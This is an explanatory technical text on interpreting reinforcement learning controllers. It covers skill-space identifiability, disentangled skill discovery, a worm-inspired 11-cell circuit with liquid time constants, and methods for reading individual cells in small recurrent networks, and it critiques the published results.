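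Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much these can achieve for contrastive successor features (CSF), the simplified relative of METRA. They proved that under certain conditions, CSF's network φ recovers the true state of the environment up to a linear transformation:

φ(o′) − φ(o) = A (s′ − s)

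Here o and o′ are successive observations, s and s′ are the true states behind them, and A is a fixed matrix. The proof assumes the following:

- The skills are directions that together span all the dimensions of the state.
- Every change of state has the same length, and its direction clusters around the direction of the active skill.
- Over all skills together, the changes point in every direction equally often.
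- An ideal observer could identify the skill from a single change.
- The network scores a step by the product (φ(o′) − φ(o))·z, is flexible enough, and reaches the best possible solution in training.
- Different states never produce the same observation.

This result rules out the warped functions of Locatello's theorem but not rotations, because A can be a rotation or any other mixture. For example, if the true state is a robot's position to the east and north, the first axis of φ could be 0.7 × east + 0.7 × north. A researcher who can record the true state in a simulator can fit a linear probe to undo the mixture and read the skill space, but only if they already know which quantities to look for.

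The conditions are also hard to meet. Reizinger and colleagues support the second and third by citing measurements of changes in φ, but these conditions concern changes in the true state. They also show that a maximum-entropy policy violates the fourth. This counts against rewarding very random actions, which DIAYN does to some extent.

### Asking people to compare pictures

Weak labels can fix the axes directly. Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*, train on pairs of images with simple comparisons, such as which image shows the door open wider or the robot closer to it. An encoder learns to give each of these factors its own dimension. The user then lists the factors that matter, and the agent practises reaching goals z in those dimensions with the reward

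r = −‖e(s′) − z‖²

where e(s′) is the encoder's output for the new situation, restricted to the chosen factors. A rotation would now conflict with the labels, because an axis that mixed the door's angle with the lighting would get some of the comparisons wrong.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the trained policy's goals have their intended meanings. A simulated robot arm had to push a blue object, sometimes with one or two other objects in the way. They gave the policy many values of z and correlated each dimension of z with the blue object's final position. The table compares the results with those of SkewFit, an earlier method that learns its goal space without labels.

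| Objects | Direction | SkewFit | With weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 1 | y | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 2 | x | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 2 | y | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| 3 | x | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 3 | y | 0.38 | 0.89 |

For SkewFit, the researchers picked the dimensions that correlated best with the object's position, which favours SkewFit somewhat in the comparison. Its results with several objects varied greatly between the five training runs, as expected if training doesn't control the axes. The labelled version is far from perfect, since a correlation of 0.78 means that a straight-line prediction from z would account for about 61% of the variation in the final position.

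The encoder needs fairly few labels, but they have to be accurate. With 1,024 comparisons, its dimensions correlated at 0.80 or better with all nine factors in a scene with three objects and changing light. When the researchers made 5% of the labels wrong, the correlations were around 0.8, and with 10% wrong they fell to between 0.6 and 0.7.

The simulator supplied the labels in these experiments. Lee and colleagues also had a person label photographs of a real robot and five coloured blocks, and the correlations for four of the blocks were between 0.625 and 0.747. This tested only the encoder, not a policy acting on the real robot.

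### Giving each factor its own skill

If the state already comes as separate quantities, a designer can build the separation into z. Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car whose speed, steering and headlights all change with a single skill variable. Learning to switch on the lights without swerving would be very hard. Their method, DUSDi, splits z into as many components as the state has factors and maximises

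J = Σ [ I(Sⁱ; Zⁱ) − λ I(S⁻ⁱ; Zⁱ) ]

I(Sⁱ; Zⁱ) is the mutual information between a component and its own factor, and I(S⁻ⁱ; Zⁱ) is that between the component and all the other factors. Discriminators estimate both, as in DIAYN. The designer's division of the state determines which component goes with which factor, so a policy that mixed speed and headlights in one component would lose reward.

Suppose the headlight component has four possible values, and a discriminator that sees only the headlights gives the true value a probability of 0.9. If the other factors contain no information about this component, the second discriminator gives the true value a probability of 0.25, and the reward for the component is ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.25, or about 0.03. If the second discriminator can also give the true value a probability of 0.9, based on speed and steering, the reward drops to about −0.09. The weight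 λ is 0.1 in all the experiments. Hu and colleagues keep it below 1 because some side effects are unavoidable, for example when a robot has to move one object to reach another.

The DUSDi paper compares DUSDi with a version of DIAYN that has the same skill components but is trained only on DIAYN's objective. The disentanglement score is close to 1 if each component relates to a single factor and close to 0 if each relates equally to all of them. Informativeness measures how accurately the factors can be predicted from the components.

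| Environment | Disentanglement, DUSDi | Disentanglement, DIAYN | Informativeness, DUSDi | Informativeness, DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point agent that collects ammunition and shoots | 0.864 | 0.016 | 0.897 | 0.821 |
| Ten agents with ten stations | 0.705 | 0.002 | 0.849 | 0.791 |
| Household robot | 0.833 | 0.017 | 0.854 | 0.752 |

The DIAYN columns illustrate the rotation problem. DIAYN's skills carry almost as much information about the environment as DUSDi's, but that information is spread across all the components, so no single component has a meaning.

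The scores are averages over only three training runs, and they measure nearly the same thing that DUSDi trains for. The longer version of Locatello's study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree, but the choice of measure is unlikely to explain a gap between 0.8 and 0.02.

DUSDi needs a list of factors. Hu and colleagues showed on the ten-agent task that an image-processing network can supply this list, but the components are then only as meaningful as the factors the network finds. The values within a component also have no names. A user who knows that the third component controls the headlights still has to try its values to find the one that switches them on.

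In *Complex Skill Acquisition Through Simple Skill Imitation Learning*, Pasula (2020) tried to build a skill space in which z values add, so that a backflip's z would equal the sum of the z values for jumping, tucking the knees, rolling backwards and thrusting the arms down. Pasula calls such a space interpretable, but measured only how closely a simulated humanoid reproduced the demonstrated movements. The error fell, but that doesn't show that people could interpret the sums.

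Skills can have names from the start if they come from a language model, as in the 2026 systems SCALAR and NEXUS. Each skill in these systems has its own description or reward instead of sharing axes with others. This avoids the rotation problem, but the name may not fit everything the skill learns, as with "fight" in NEXUS.

### Can a person predict what a skill will do?

Even a skill with a clear name may be hard to predict over a long run. "Push the block right" has a different outcome if there is a wall to the right, and small differences early in the run can grow. *Zero-Shot Skill Composition and Simulation-to-Real Transfer by Learning Task Representations* (2018) raises this problem for latent skills in robotics. The paper's method runs the skills in a simulator and uses the outcomes to choose between them, without trying to read the skill space.

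Choosing z by simulation can work well for control if the simulator is accurate. The axes don't need to be readable, because the simulator gives the outcome for any z. But the only explanation this offers for a choice is that the chosen z had the best simulated result. Someone who wants to know what the robot would do from a different starting point has to run the simulation again.

InfoGAIL's accuracy, the correlations in Lee and colleagues' study and DUSDi's scores all compare one set of numbers with another, without measuring what a person can do with the skill space. A direct test could use the comparison Barez and colleagues propose. One group would watch ten runs with the value of z shown beside each, while another would watch the same runs without it. Both would then predict the outcome of new runs, with the first group again seeing z. If the first group did no better, z would not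 be helping them, however high its disentanglement score. To test steering, researchers could ask people to move a block to a marked spot by setting z, and count how many attempts they need.

Such tests should include starting points that the participants haven't seen. Lee and colleagues' plots of the blue object's path, for instance, vary z from one fixed starting position. They show clearly that one dimension of z moves the object sideways and the other moves it forwards and back, but someone who learned the skill space from these plots might wrongly predict how an object in a corner would move.

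### Selecting a behaviour without knowing how it works

If someone sets InfoGAIL's code to the value for overtaking on the left and the car does so, the intervention supports the claim that the code controls the side. It doesn't show how the network gets from the camera image to the steering angle, because the code is only one input to that computation. Two policies could respond to the code in the same way even if one estimates the gap from the other car's position and the second estimates it from that car's shadow. They would behave alike until a cloudy day removed the shadow.

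The same limit applies to a perfectly disentangled skill space. If DUSDi's steering component changes only the steering, a user can turn the car without changing the lights, but can't tell from z which features of the road the policy uses to carry out the turn.

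## How does a controller built on a worm's reflex circuit work, and what do its cells show?

The readable-cell proposal explains a policy by looking at the cells inside its network. One line of work took a network small enough for this from the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells whose connections biologists have mapped. When someone taps its dish, the worm moves forwards or backwards, and biologists have traced this reflex to a small circuit.

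Lechner, Grosu and Hasani (2017), in *Worm-level Control through Search-based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the wiring of the worm's reflex circuit and retrained its parameters for the inverted pendulum, a task much like cart-pole. They compared the worm, which moves away from a touch at either end, to the cart, which has to respond to a pole falling to either side. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *A Natural Lottery Ticket Winner*, extended the idea to other tasks, called such a controller an ordinary neural circuit, and described its dynamics as "fully interpretable at the cell-level". The earlier papers call it a "neuronal circuit policy", which is different from the neural circuit policy, a 2020 driving network with designed wiring.

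### Eleven cells and 28 connections

The 2020 circuit has 11 cells, each of which stands for a class of similar cells in the worm.

| Layer | Cells | Role in the worm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | PLM, PVD | respond to touch at the back |
| Sensory | AVM, ALM | respond to touch at the front |
| Interneurons | PVC, AVD, DVA | combine signals and pass them on |
| Command | AVB, AVA | drive forward (AVB) and backward (AVA) movement |
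| Motor | FWD, REV | move the body forwards (FWD) and backwards (REV) |

About 11 of the 28 connections lead from the sensory cells into the middle of the circuit, 15 link interneurons and command cells with each other, and 2 lead from the command cells to the motor cells. The 15 middle connections form loops, so the circuit is recurrent. The circuit's 11 cells could have 11 × 11 = 121 one-way connections, so it leaves out 77% of them.

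A sensory cell's voltage runs from −70 millivolts (inactive) to −20 (fully active), so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two cells. In the mountain car task, ALM represents velocity to the right and PVD velocity to the left. The *Supplementary Material* to the 2020 paper gives a velocity range of ±0.12, so a leftward velocity of 0.03 puts PVD a quarter of the way up its range, at −57.5 millivolts, while ALM stays at −70. The range given for position is only ±0.02, on a track that runs from −1.2 to 0.6. If that figure is right, the position cells are either inactive or fully active almost everywhere on the track, and show little more than which side of zero the car is on.

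The motor cells work in reverse, turning voltages into a force, which in this version of the task can take any value from −1 to 1. If FWD is at −45 millivolts, it contributes a force of 0.5 to the right. If REV is at −60 millivolts, it contributes 0.2 to the left, so the net force is 0.3 to the right.

### What a cell computes

The cells in the middle and at the output follow an equation from the biophysics of nerve cells. For a cell with voltage V,

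C dV/dt = G (E_leak − V) + Σ ω̂_j (V_j − V) + Σ ω_j g_j (E_j − V)

C is the cell's capacitance, its ability to store charge. Each term on the right is a current:

- The leak, with conductance G, pulls the voltage towards a resting value E_leak.
- A gap junction, with conductance ω̂_j, is a direct electrical contact that pulls the voltage towards that of cell j.
- A chemical synapse from cell j pulls the voltage towards E_j, which is 0 millivolts if the synapse is excitatory and −90 if it is inhibitory.

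A chemical synapse has a maximum conductance ω_j, and the sending cell's voltage determines what fraction of it is open:

g_j = 1 / (1 + exp(−σ_j (V_j − μ)))

The researchers fix μ at −40 millivolts, so the synapse is half open when the sending cell is at that voltage. With a slope σ_j of 0.1 per millivolt, it is 5% open when the sending cell is at −70 millivolts and 88% open at −20 millivolts.

Collecting the terms that contain V shows how fast the cell responds:

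C dV/dt = A − B V

A = G E_leak + Σ ω̂_j V_j + Σ ω_j g_j E_j

B = G + Σ ω̂_j + Σ ω_j g_j

If the other cells hold still for a moment, the solution is

V(t) = A/B + (V(0) − A/B) exp(−B t / C)

The voltage moves towards A/B, and after C/B seconds about 37% of the original gap remains. This time is the cell's time constant:

τ = C / (G + Σ ω̂_j + Σ ω_j g_j)

Take a cell with a capacitance of 0.1 farads, a leak of 1 siemens towards −70 millivolts, and one excitatory synapse with a maximum conductance of 2 siemens. (These values are enormous for a nerve cell, but only their ratios affect the result.)

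| Synapse | Total conductance | Time constant | Voltage the cell moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 S | 0.1 s | −70 mV |
| Half open | 2 S | 0.05 s | −35 mV |
| Fully open | 3 S | 0.033 s | −23 mV |

The input therefore changes how fast the cell moves as well as where it is heading. In a conventional continuous-time recurrent network, each cell's time constant is a fixed number. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators*, named this design after its varying time constant and proved that τ stays within limits:

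C / (G + Σ ω̂_j + Σ ω_j) ≤ τ ≤ C / (G + Σ ω̂_j)

In the example, these limits are 0.033 and 0.1 seconds. A reader can calculate them for any cell from its parameters, without running the circuit. The same paper proves that such networks can approximate any finite stretch of a smooth dynamical system as closely as one likes. But the proof sets no limit on the number of hidden cells, so the result does not guarantee that a circuit of 11 cells can do this.

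A computer advances the circuit in short steps of length Δt:

V_new = ((C/Δt) V_old + A) / (C/Δt + B)

With steps of 0.01 seconds and the synapse half open, a cell at −70 millivolts moves to (10 × (−70) − 70) / 12, or about −64.2 millivolts. The observation sets the four sensory cells directly, so a full step takes seven such calculations and can be done by hand.

### Training by random changes

Training adjusts the conductances, synapse slopes, capacitances and resting voltages. It does not change which cells connect, or whether a connection is a gap junction, an excitatory synapse or an inhibitory synapse. Training cannot add a connection, but it can in effect remove one by reducing its conductance to zero.

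Hasani and colleagues train the circuit with adaptive random search, which needs only the total reward of each run:

1. Run the current circuit several times and estimate its return.
2. Add random noise to all the parameters at once.
3. Run the altered circuit and estimate its return in the same way.
4. If the altered circuit did better, keep it and multiply the size of the noise by a factor α, which is at least 1. Otherwise, go back to the old parameters and divide the noise by α.
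5. After a long series of failures, estimate the current circuit's return again, in case its earlier score was luck.

With α = 1.2, for example, noise of size 0.1 grows to 0.12 after a success and shrinks to about 0.083 after a failure. The search therefore takes larger steps while it is making progress and smaller ones when it is stuck.

A candidate's return can be averaged over all its runs or only the worst ones. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018) ran each candidate 20 times on the pendulum and averaged the worst 10, because a pole that happens to start almost upright gets a high return without any skill. On the mountain car they averaged all 20 runs, because that task gives a positive reward only at the top of the hill. Early in training, a few runs get there by luck, and discarding them would remove the only sign of progress the search can use.

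The search runs each candidate 20 times, so testing 25,000 candidates on the pendulum takes 500,000 runs, and testing 50,000 on the mountain car takes a million.

### How well the circuit performs

In the 2017 experiment, the circuit reached the maximum return of 1,000 on the pendulum after 12 hours of search. But the cart drifted slowly towards one end of its track, because the circuit received the pole's angle and angular velocity but not the cart's position. For later experiments, the researchers replaced the angular velocity with the position. *Re-purposing Compact Neuronal Circuit Policies to Govern Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018) describes how they also added a bonus of up to 20% for staying near the centre. The bonus raises the maximum return to about 1,200.

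The 2020 paper compares the circuit with a small fully connected network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory) and randomly wired circuits with the same kinds of cell and synapse. All have the same number of cells and were trained with the same search. The table gives average returns, with the share of successful runs in brackets.

| Controller | Inverted pendulum | Mountain car | HalfCheetah |
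|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural circuit | 1,169 (90%) | 91.5 (80%) | 2,587 (73%) |
| Fully connected network | 1,177 (100%) | 95.9 (100%) | 1,272 (0%) |
| LSTM | 629 (40%) | 97.5 (100%) | 1,589 (10%) |
| Randomly wired circuit | 138 (10%) | 54.0 (50%) | 1,743 (50%) |

The worm's circuit does no better than the fully connected network on the two simple tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it scores about twice as high as the fully connected network.

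That lead is over very small networks. For HalfCheetah, the circuit has 102 trainable parameters, the fully connected network 104 and the LSTM 169. Their similar sizes make the comparison reasonable, but a neural policy for this task would normally be far larger. Random search may also suit some designs better than others. Hasani and colleagues also compare the circuit with networks trained by two standard gradient-based methods, PPO and A2C. These scored 1,187 and 1,191 respectively on the pendulum, and 94.6 and 86.4 on the mountain car, but the comparison did not include HalfCheetah. The half-cheetah network that Bastani and colleagues copied into a tree scored 4,189, about 60% more than the worm's circuit, although differences between simulator versions make this comparison rough.

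The reported figures also conflict. Elsewhere in the 2020 paper, the same circuit scores 866 on the pendulum and 2,891 on HalfCheetah. The table's success rates supposedly come from ten runs, but ten runs can't produce a rate of 72.7% (rounded above), which would fit 8 out of 11. The mountain car average of 91.5 already appeared in the 2018 preprint by Lechner and colleagues, which states that its averages cover only successful searches. The preprint and the *Supplementary Material* both give a success rate of 25% among 12 searches on this task, while the table gives 80%.

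The other controllers' averages probably include failed runs, because some of their results vary widely between runs. The LSTM's standard deviation on the pendulum, for example, is 453. If the circuit's averages exclude failed runs, the comparison is biased in its favor. This may not change the ranking on HalfCheetah, where the circuit leads the small controllers by a wide margin, but a claim that it matches them on the simple tasks needs averages that treat failures the same way for every controller.

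### Does the worm's wiring help?

The title of the 2020 paper refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that can learn a task on their own as well as the whole network can. Hasani and colleagues suggest that evolution has already produced such a subnetwork in the worm.

Part of their evidence comes from the wiring diagram alone. They treat each connection as a pipe with a random capacity and calculate the greatest flow from the sensory cells to a motor cell. They compared the worm's layout with 40,000 random networks. The worm's flow to the motor cell FWD was 15% higher than in the least restricted random networks, but only 1% higher than in those that allowed direct connections from sensory to command cells and excluded duplicate connections and self-connections. So almost all of the advantage comes from a few general layout rules rather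 than the exact choice of connections. High flow also doesn't guarantee good control.

The comparison with trained random circuits is more direct evidence, and the worm's circuit beat them on every task. But the random circuits followed only one layout rule, that no connection may lead into a sensory cell. A fairer test of the worm's particular wiring would be to train random circuits that follow all the general layout rules. Such circuits had almost the same flow as the worm's.

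On HalfCheetah, even the randomly wired circuits scored higher on average than the fully connected network and the LSTM. This suggests some of the advantage on this task comes from the equation that all the circuits use for their cells and synapses, although the scores varied a lot between runs.

### Reading the cells of a parking rover

The main demonstration of readability is a wheeled rover that parks itself. Hasani and colleagues trained the circuit in a simulator, where the rover had to pass a series of checkpoints by driving forward, turning left, driving forward, turning right, driving forward and stopping. At each checkpoint's deadline, the reward was minus the rover's distance from that checkpoint. PVD and PLM received the two coordinates of the rover's position, ALM its orientation and AVM a start signal.

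They then ran the trained circuit on a real Pioneer robot and judged its parking "reasonable". This shows that the controller can work outside the simulator, but not how reliably, because they report neither the parking error nor the number of attempts.

For this task, the output has three motor cells: RGT turns the rover right, LFT turns it left, and FWD drives it forward. When the researchers coloured the rover's path by each cell's activity, the command cell AVA was highly active during the right turn and the command cell AVB during the left turn. Readers can check this simple account against the plots.

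AVA's activity in right turns is mostly a consequence of how the researchers connected the outputs. AVA controls the right-turn (RGT) and forward (FWD) outputs, while AVB controls the left-turn (LFT) and forward outputs. Since the circuit can turn right only through AVA, a circuit that parks successfully almost has to activate AVA in the right turn. The design constrained the interneurons less, so their activity is more informative. Lechner and colleagues report that AVD's voltage was higher in right turns and lower in left turns, and that PVC and DVA combined incoming signals for AVB.

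The researchers also trained a version in which AVA controlled turning right and driving backwards, while AVB controlled turning left and driving forwards. This circuit learned to follow the checkpoints, although it had to use both command cells together, at intermediate levels of activity, to drive forwards while turning right. Labelling AVB "the left-turn cell" would be wrong for this circuit, because AVB is also needed for turning right while driving forwards.

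The interneurons' roles also change between tasks. On the pendulum, AVD worked with AVM, AVA and REV to stop the pole falling to the left, while PLM, PVC, AVB and FWD handled the other side, much like the competing reflexes in the worm. On the mountain car, the wiring was the same, but AVD joined AVM, AVB and FWD to push the car when it reached its highest point on the left. Knowing AVD's role in one trained circuit therefore doesn't establish its role in another. Each of these published readings describes a single trained circuit, and repeating the search on the same task might also give different roles.

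### What the time constants add

The equation for τ, the time constant, gives another way to interpret the cells, and the *Supplementary Material* lists the range of τ for each cell in the parking circuit.

| Cell | Shortest τ (seconds) | Longest τ (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| PVC | 0.013 | 0.37 |
| DVA | 0.066 | 0.17 |
| AVD | 0.00020 | 0.00097 |
| AVA | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| AVB | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| LFT | 0.00029 | 0.0020 |
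| RGT | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| FWD | 4.045 | 4.05 |

Hasani and colleagues report that the time constants of PVC and AVA change most, and link this to the cells' ability to switch between phases of an output. This is true of the change in seconds, but as a ratio, AVA's time constant changes less than LFT's. PVC's changes 28-fold, LFT's about 7-fold, and AVD's and AVA's each a little less than 5-fold.

Chemical synapses change a cell's time constant as they open and close, while gap junctions don't. AVB's time constant doesn't change to the precision given, which suggests that chemical synapses have almost no influence on the cell and that any changing input arrives through gap junctions. A reader can infer this from the equation and two numbers, and could check it against the trained conductances. Reaching a comparable conclusion about a cell in a large network would be much harder.

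### A rule for labelling contributions

Hasani and colleagues also introduce a rule for labelling a cell's contribution to a motor cell. It works as follows:

1. Record both voltages throughout a run and plot one against the other.
2. Find the slope between each pair of successive points, and convert it to an angle between −90 and 90 degrees.
3. Make a histogram of the angles. Let P be the number of positive angles and N the number of negative ones.
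4. Label the contribution positive if P is more than half of N, and negative if N is more than half of P. Otherwise, say that the cell contributes in phases, sometimes moving with the motor cell and sometimes against it.

If a cell rises from −60 to −55 millivolts while RGT rises from −65 to −63, the slope is 2/5 and the angle is about 22 degrees, which adds one to P. For RGT, the researchers labelled AVM, AVD and AVA positive and PVD, PLM and PVC negative, and found that DVA and AVB changed with the phase.

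The rule as printed can't produce this result. With 60 positive angles and 40 negative ones, each count is more than half the other, so the contribution is labeled both positive and negative. This happens whenever the positive share lies between one third and two thirds. The phase label requires P ≤ N/2 and N ≤ P/2, where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative angles. These conditions imply P ≤ P/4, which is possible only if both numbers are zero. A cell whose voltage ever rises or falls along with a change in the motor cell can therefore never get the phase label.

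The *Supplementary Material* also gives the threshold as one half, so this doesn't look like a single slip. The researchers must have used a different threshold or judged the histograms by eye. A simple fix, which is not from their papers, is to label a contribution positive if P is more than twice N, negative if N is more than twice P, and phase-dependent otherwise.

| Positive angles | Negative angles | Printed rule | Repaired rule |
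|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | positive | positive |
| 60 | 40 | positive and negative | phase-dependent |
| 50 | 50 | positive and negative | phase-dependent |
| 20 | 80 | negative | negative |

Apart from exact ties at two to one, the repair keeps every label that the printed rule assigns without contradiction.

Even the repaired rule ignores the order of the angles. A cell that moves with RGT for five seconds and against it for the next five gets the same counts as a cell that is unrelated to RGT and agrees with it half the time by chance. Justifying the phase label would also require checking that the sign stays the same for long stretches.

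Slow cells also cause a problem because they respond late. Suppose a cell excites RGT and its voltage rises and falls once every two seconds. If RGT has a time constant of 0.65 seconds, its voltage lags the cell's by about 64 degrees, and the two voltages move in the same direction only about 64% of the time. The repaired rule would classify this contribution as phase-dependent, although the connection is always excitatory. Correcting for the delay before comparing the voltages would help.

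The rule also counts every time step equally, so tiny drifts during a long straight drive can outnumber the large changes during a short turn. The label then reflects the straight drive, where the cell matters least.

### What the readings leave untested

The coloured paths and histograms show which voltages change together, but not what would happen if a cell behaved differently. AVM, for example, counts as a positive contributor to right turns, even though its input is the start signal, not a measurement of the rover's position. It may influence RGT through the interneurons, or its voltage may have changed in the same direction as RGT's at the relevant times without affecting it.

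Hasani and colleagues did not silence any cell in the 2020 paper or its supplement. In a simulator, it would be easy to hold AVD at its average voltage, repeat the parking task and compare the turns. If AVD supports right turns, they should become weaker, and left turns should change less. Barez and colleagues' scores for necessity and specificity would measure both effects. Holding AVA's voltage constant would be a less useful test, because AVA is RGT's only source of commands and the result can be predicted from the wiring.

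Anyone can calculate the effect of such a change from the equations, as they could for a network of any size. To support the claim that the circuit can be understood cell by cell, someone would have to write down what AVD does, predict the rover's path without it, and only then run the circuit.

### What the circuit receives on HalfCheetah

The circuit's cells are hardest to interpret in HalfCheetah, the task where it achieved its best result. HalfCheetah supplies 17 observations and requires six motor commands, far more than the circuit can handle directly. Hasani and colleagues therefore added a linear layer that reduces the observations to two numbers for the four sensory cells, and another that turns the voltages of the two motor cells into the six commands.

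An active PVD means that the car is moving left on the mountain car task, but on HalfCheetah it means that a weighted sum of 17 joint angles, speeds and other readings has a particular sign. A reader has to interpret the 17 weights to say what PVD responds to, and very different postures can produce the same sum. The motor cells are equally hard to label, because each affects all six joints.

The layers contain 17 × 2 + 2 × 6 = 46 weights, not counting any constants, compared with 28 connections in the circuit. The layers could account for a good part of the performance. A useful comparison would be a controller without the circuit, in which a single linear layer connects the observations to the commands. This would need 17 × 6 = 102 weights, the same as the total the researchers report for their controller, but they did not include it among the rivals. The supplement's histograms cover only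 the pendulum, the mountain car and the rover, not HalfCheetah.

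## Do the cells of small controllers have separate roles?

A cell has a separate role if it responds to one thing and no other cell responds to the same thing. Researchers retrained the worm circuit and named roles for its cells, but the roles changed from task to task, and nobody checked them by silencing a cell. There is better evidence from other recurrent networks.

### Cells that track brackets

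Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, studied LSTMs that predict text one character at a time. They found cells that keep track of line length, quotes and brackets. An LSTM cell can do this because it carries a memory value c from one step to the next:

c_new = f × c_old + i × z

output = o × tanh(c_new)

Here z is a candidate for the new memory, and the gates f, i and o, each between 0 and 1, control how much of the old memory the cell keeps (f), how much of z it adds (i) and how much it outputs (o). With c_old = 0.8, f = 0.95, i = 0.1 and z = −0.5, the new memory is 0.76 − 0.05 = 0.71, so the cell keeps most of its value. A cell can store the fact that a bracket is open by holding f near 1 and i near 0 until the bracket closes. But each gate depends on the previous outputs of all the cells in the layer, so a reader can't work out one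 cell's behaviour from its own weights alone.

*LSTMVis* (2016) describes a tool for browsing such cells and reports a test of it on an artificial language where the right answer is known. The strings contain brackets nested up to four deep, and every digit has to match the depth at its position. The researchers trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 cells, selected a stretch at depth four, and searched for cells that were active there. Several cells matched, so the network had readable cells for nesting depth, but the role was not confined to a single cell.

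Both studies show that some cells are readable, which is a much weaker claim than that every cell is.

### Auditing LSTM cells one at a time

Engineers often study an unknown device by feeding it a standard signal and measuring the response. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, did this with LSTM cells. They took each cell out of a trained network, kept only its own weights, and fed it a step (a sudden jump from 0 to 1) and a sine wave. They then measured five things:

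- how far the output moves after the step
- how long it takes to settle near its final value
- how large the output's swings are in response to the wave
- how fast the output swings
- whether it moves with the wave or against it

Hasani and colleagues expected cells with large responses to matter most to the network. To check, they removed cells one by one from four networks of 128 cells, trained on handwritten digits, stock prices, carbon dioxide levels and protein structure. In the digit and carbon dioxide networks, removing cells with large responses did more damage. In the protein network, every removal did about the same damage, which they say their measurements had also predicted.

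This audit included interventions, but none of its four networks performed a control task. It measured how strongly and how fast each cell responds, not what it responds to, so two cells with identical scores could respond to quite different things. Isolating a cell also removes the influence of the other 127, and the researchers acknowledge that simple test signals can't capture everything an LSTM does.

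Hasani and colleagues also varied the network's size and found that the response to the wave shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of cells. A cell in a network of 320 would respond about a tenth as strongly as one in a network of 32. This favors small controllers, since a cell with a large effect is easier to study. But that cell may still have more than one job. A network with fewer cells than things to track may have to share cells among them, as the delivery robot did with two cells and three facts.

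### A driving network with 19 cells

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) built a 19-cell controller that steers a car. It receives 32 features computed from the camera image and has 253 connections. Connecting every feature and every cell to every cell would take 32 × 19 + 19 × 19 = 969 connections, so the design leaves out about 74% of them.

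This neural circuit policy uses the same kind of cell as the worm circuit, with a varying time constant, but keeps only the general four-layer plan of the worm's wiring. Sensory cells feed interneurons, which feed command cells, which feed motor cells. The command cells also connect to each other, which gives the network a memory. The designer chooses the number of cells in each layer and the number of connections.

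Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, describe a small version that balances a pendulum. It has 3 sensory cells, 10 interneurons, 4 command cells and 1 motor cell. Each sensory cell sends out 4 connections and each interneuron sends out 3. There are also 2 connections among the command cells and 3 into the motor cell, for a total of 12 + 30 + 2 + 3 = 47.

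The driving network learned by imitating recorded driving, not from reward. In the doctoral thesis behind this work, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, Hasani (2020) trains such cells by gradient descent, which adjusts every connection in the direction that reduces the error. The worm circuit was trained by random search, which does not calculate that direction. According to Synced (2020), a technology news site, the driving network's errors were comparable to those of larger networks, and the whole system was 63 times smaller than a leading convolutional network.

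Lechner and colleagues also had the networks drive and added disturbances. An LSTM scored best on recorded data but drove badly when disturbed, so a low error on recordings is weak evidence that a network has learned to drive.

### What the reading of the driving cells covers

Lechner and colleagues coloured plots of the drive by each cell's activation and time constant. They also plotted cells against the steering output, and did the same for a 64-cell LSTM. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani makes the strong claim that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified".

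A person can inspect 19 plots more easily than several hundred, but these plots, like those of the parking rover, don't show whether a cell causes the turn.

The claim also covers only the part of the system after a convolutional network has converted the camera image into 32 numbers. The network does this by passing small filters over the image in several layers, and training doesn't label the resulting features. If a cell's value rises when feature 12 falls, a reader can't say what the cell responds to without knowing what on the road makes feature 12 fall, which depends on the filters. The worm circuit had the same problem on HalfCheetah, but there only a single layer of weights separated the observations from the cells.

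Hasani also told AIhub that the network concentrates on the curbside and the horizon. A saliency map can support this kind of claim about regions of the image, but the claim doesn't connect any region to a particular feature or cell. It would also need a test like the one Atrey and colleagues ran by moving objects in a game. ISTA's press release *New deep learning models* presents neural circuit policies as an alternative to black-box systems, but in a car that steers by camera, they replace only the last part of such a system.

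### Fitting a tree to each cell

Stanusoiu (2025), in *Modeling System Dynamics In Partially Observable…*, uses cells of this family to condense past observations and actions for reinforcement learning agents whose sensors are noisy, delayed or incomplete. Wang and colleagues, who include Hasani, tried to measure how separate the cells' roles are.

Their method starts from quantities that a person can name, such as the car's distance from the centre of the lane. It works as follows:

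1. Run the trained policy and record these quantities together with the activation of every cell under study.
2. For each cell, fit a small decision tree that predicts the cell's activation from the named quantities.
3. Treat each branch of the tree, from the first test to an end point, as a candidate strategy. A branch might be "the car is left of centre and moving fast".
4. Train a classifier to work backwards from the cell's activation to the branch, because the named quantities may not be available when the robot is in use.

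VIPER fits one tree to the whole policy's actions, while this method fits a separate tree to each cell. In the pendulum network, for example, the tree for one command cell only tests whether the angular velocity is above 0.33. Another cell's tree, which has five branches, tests the velocity first and then the angle if the pendulum is swinging fast enough in one direction.

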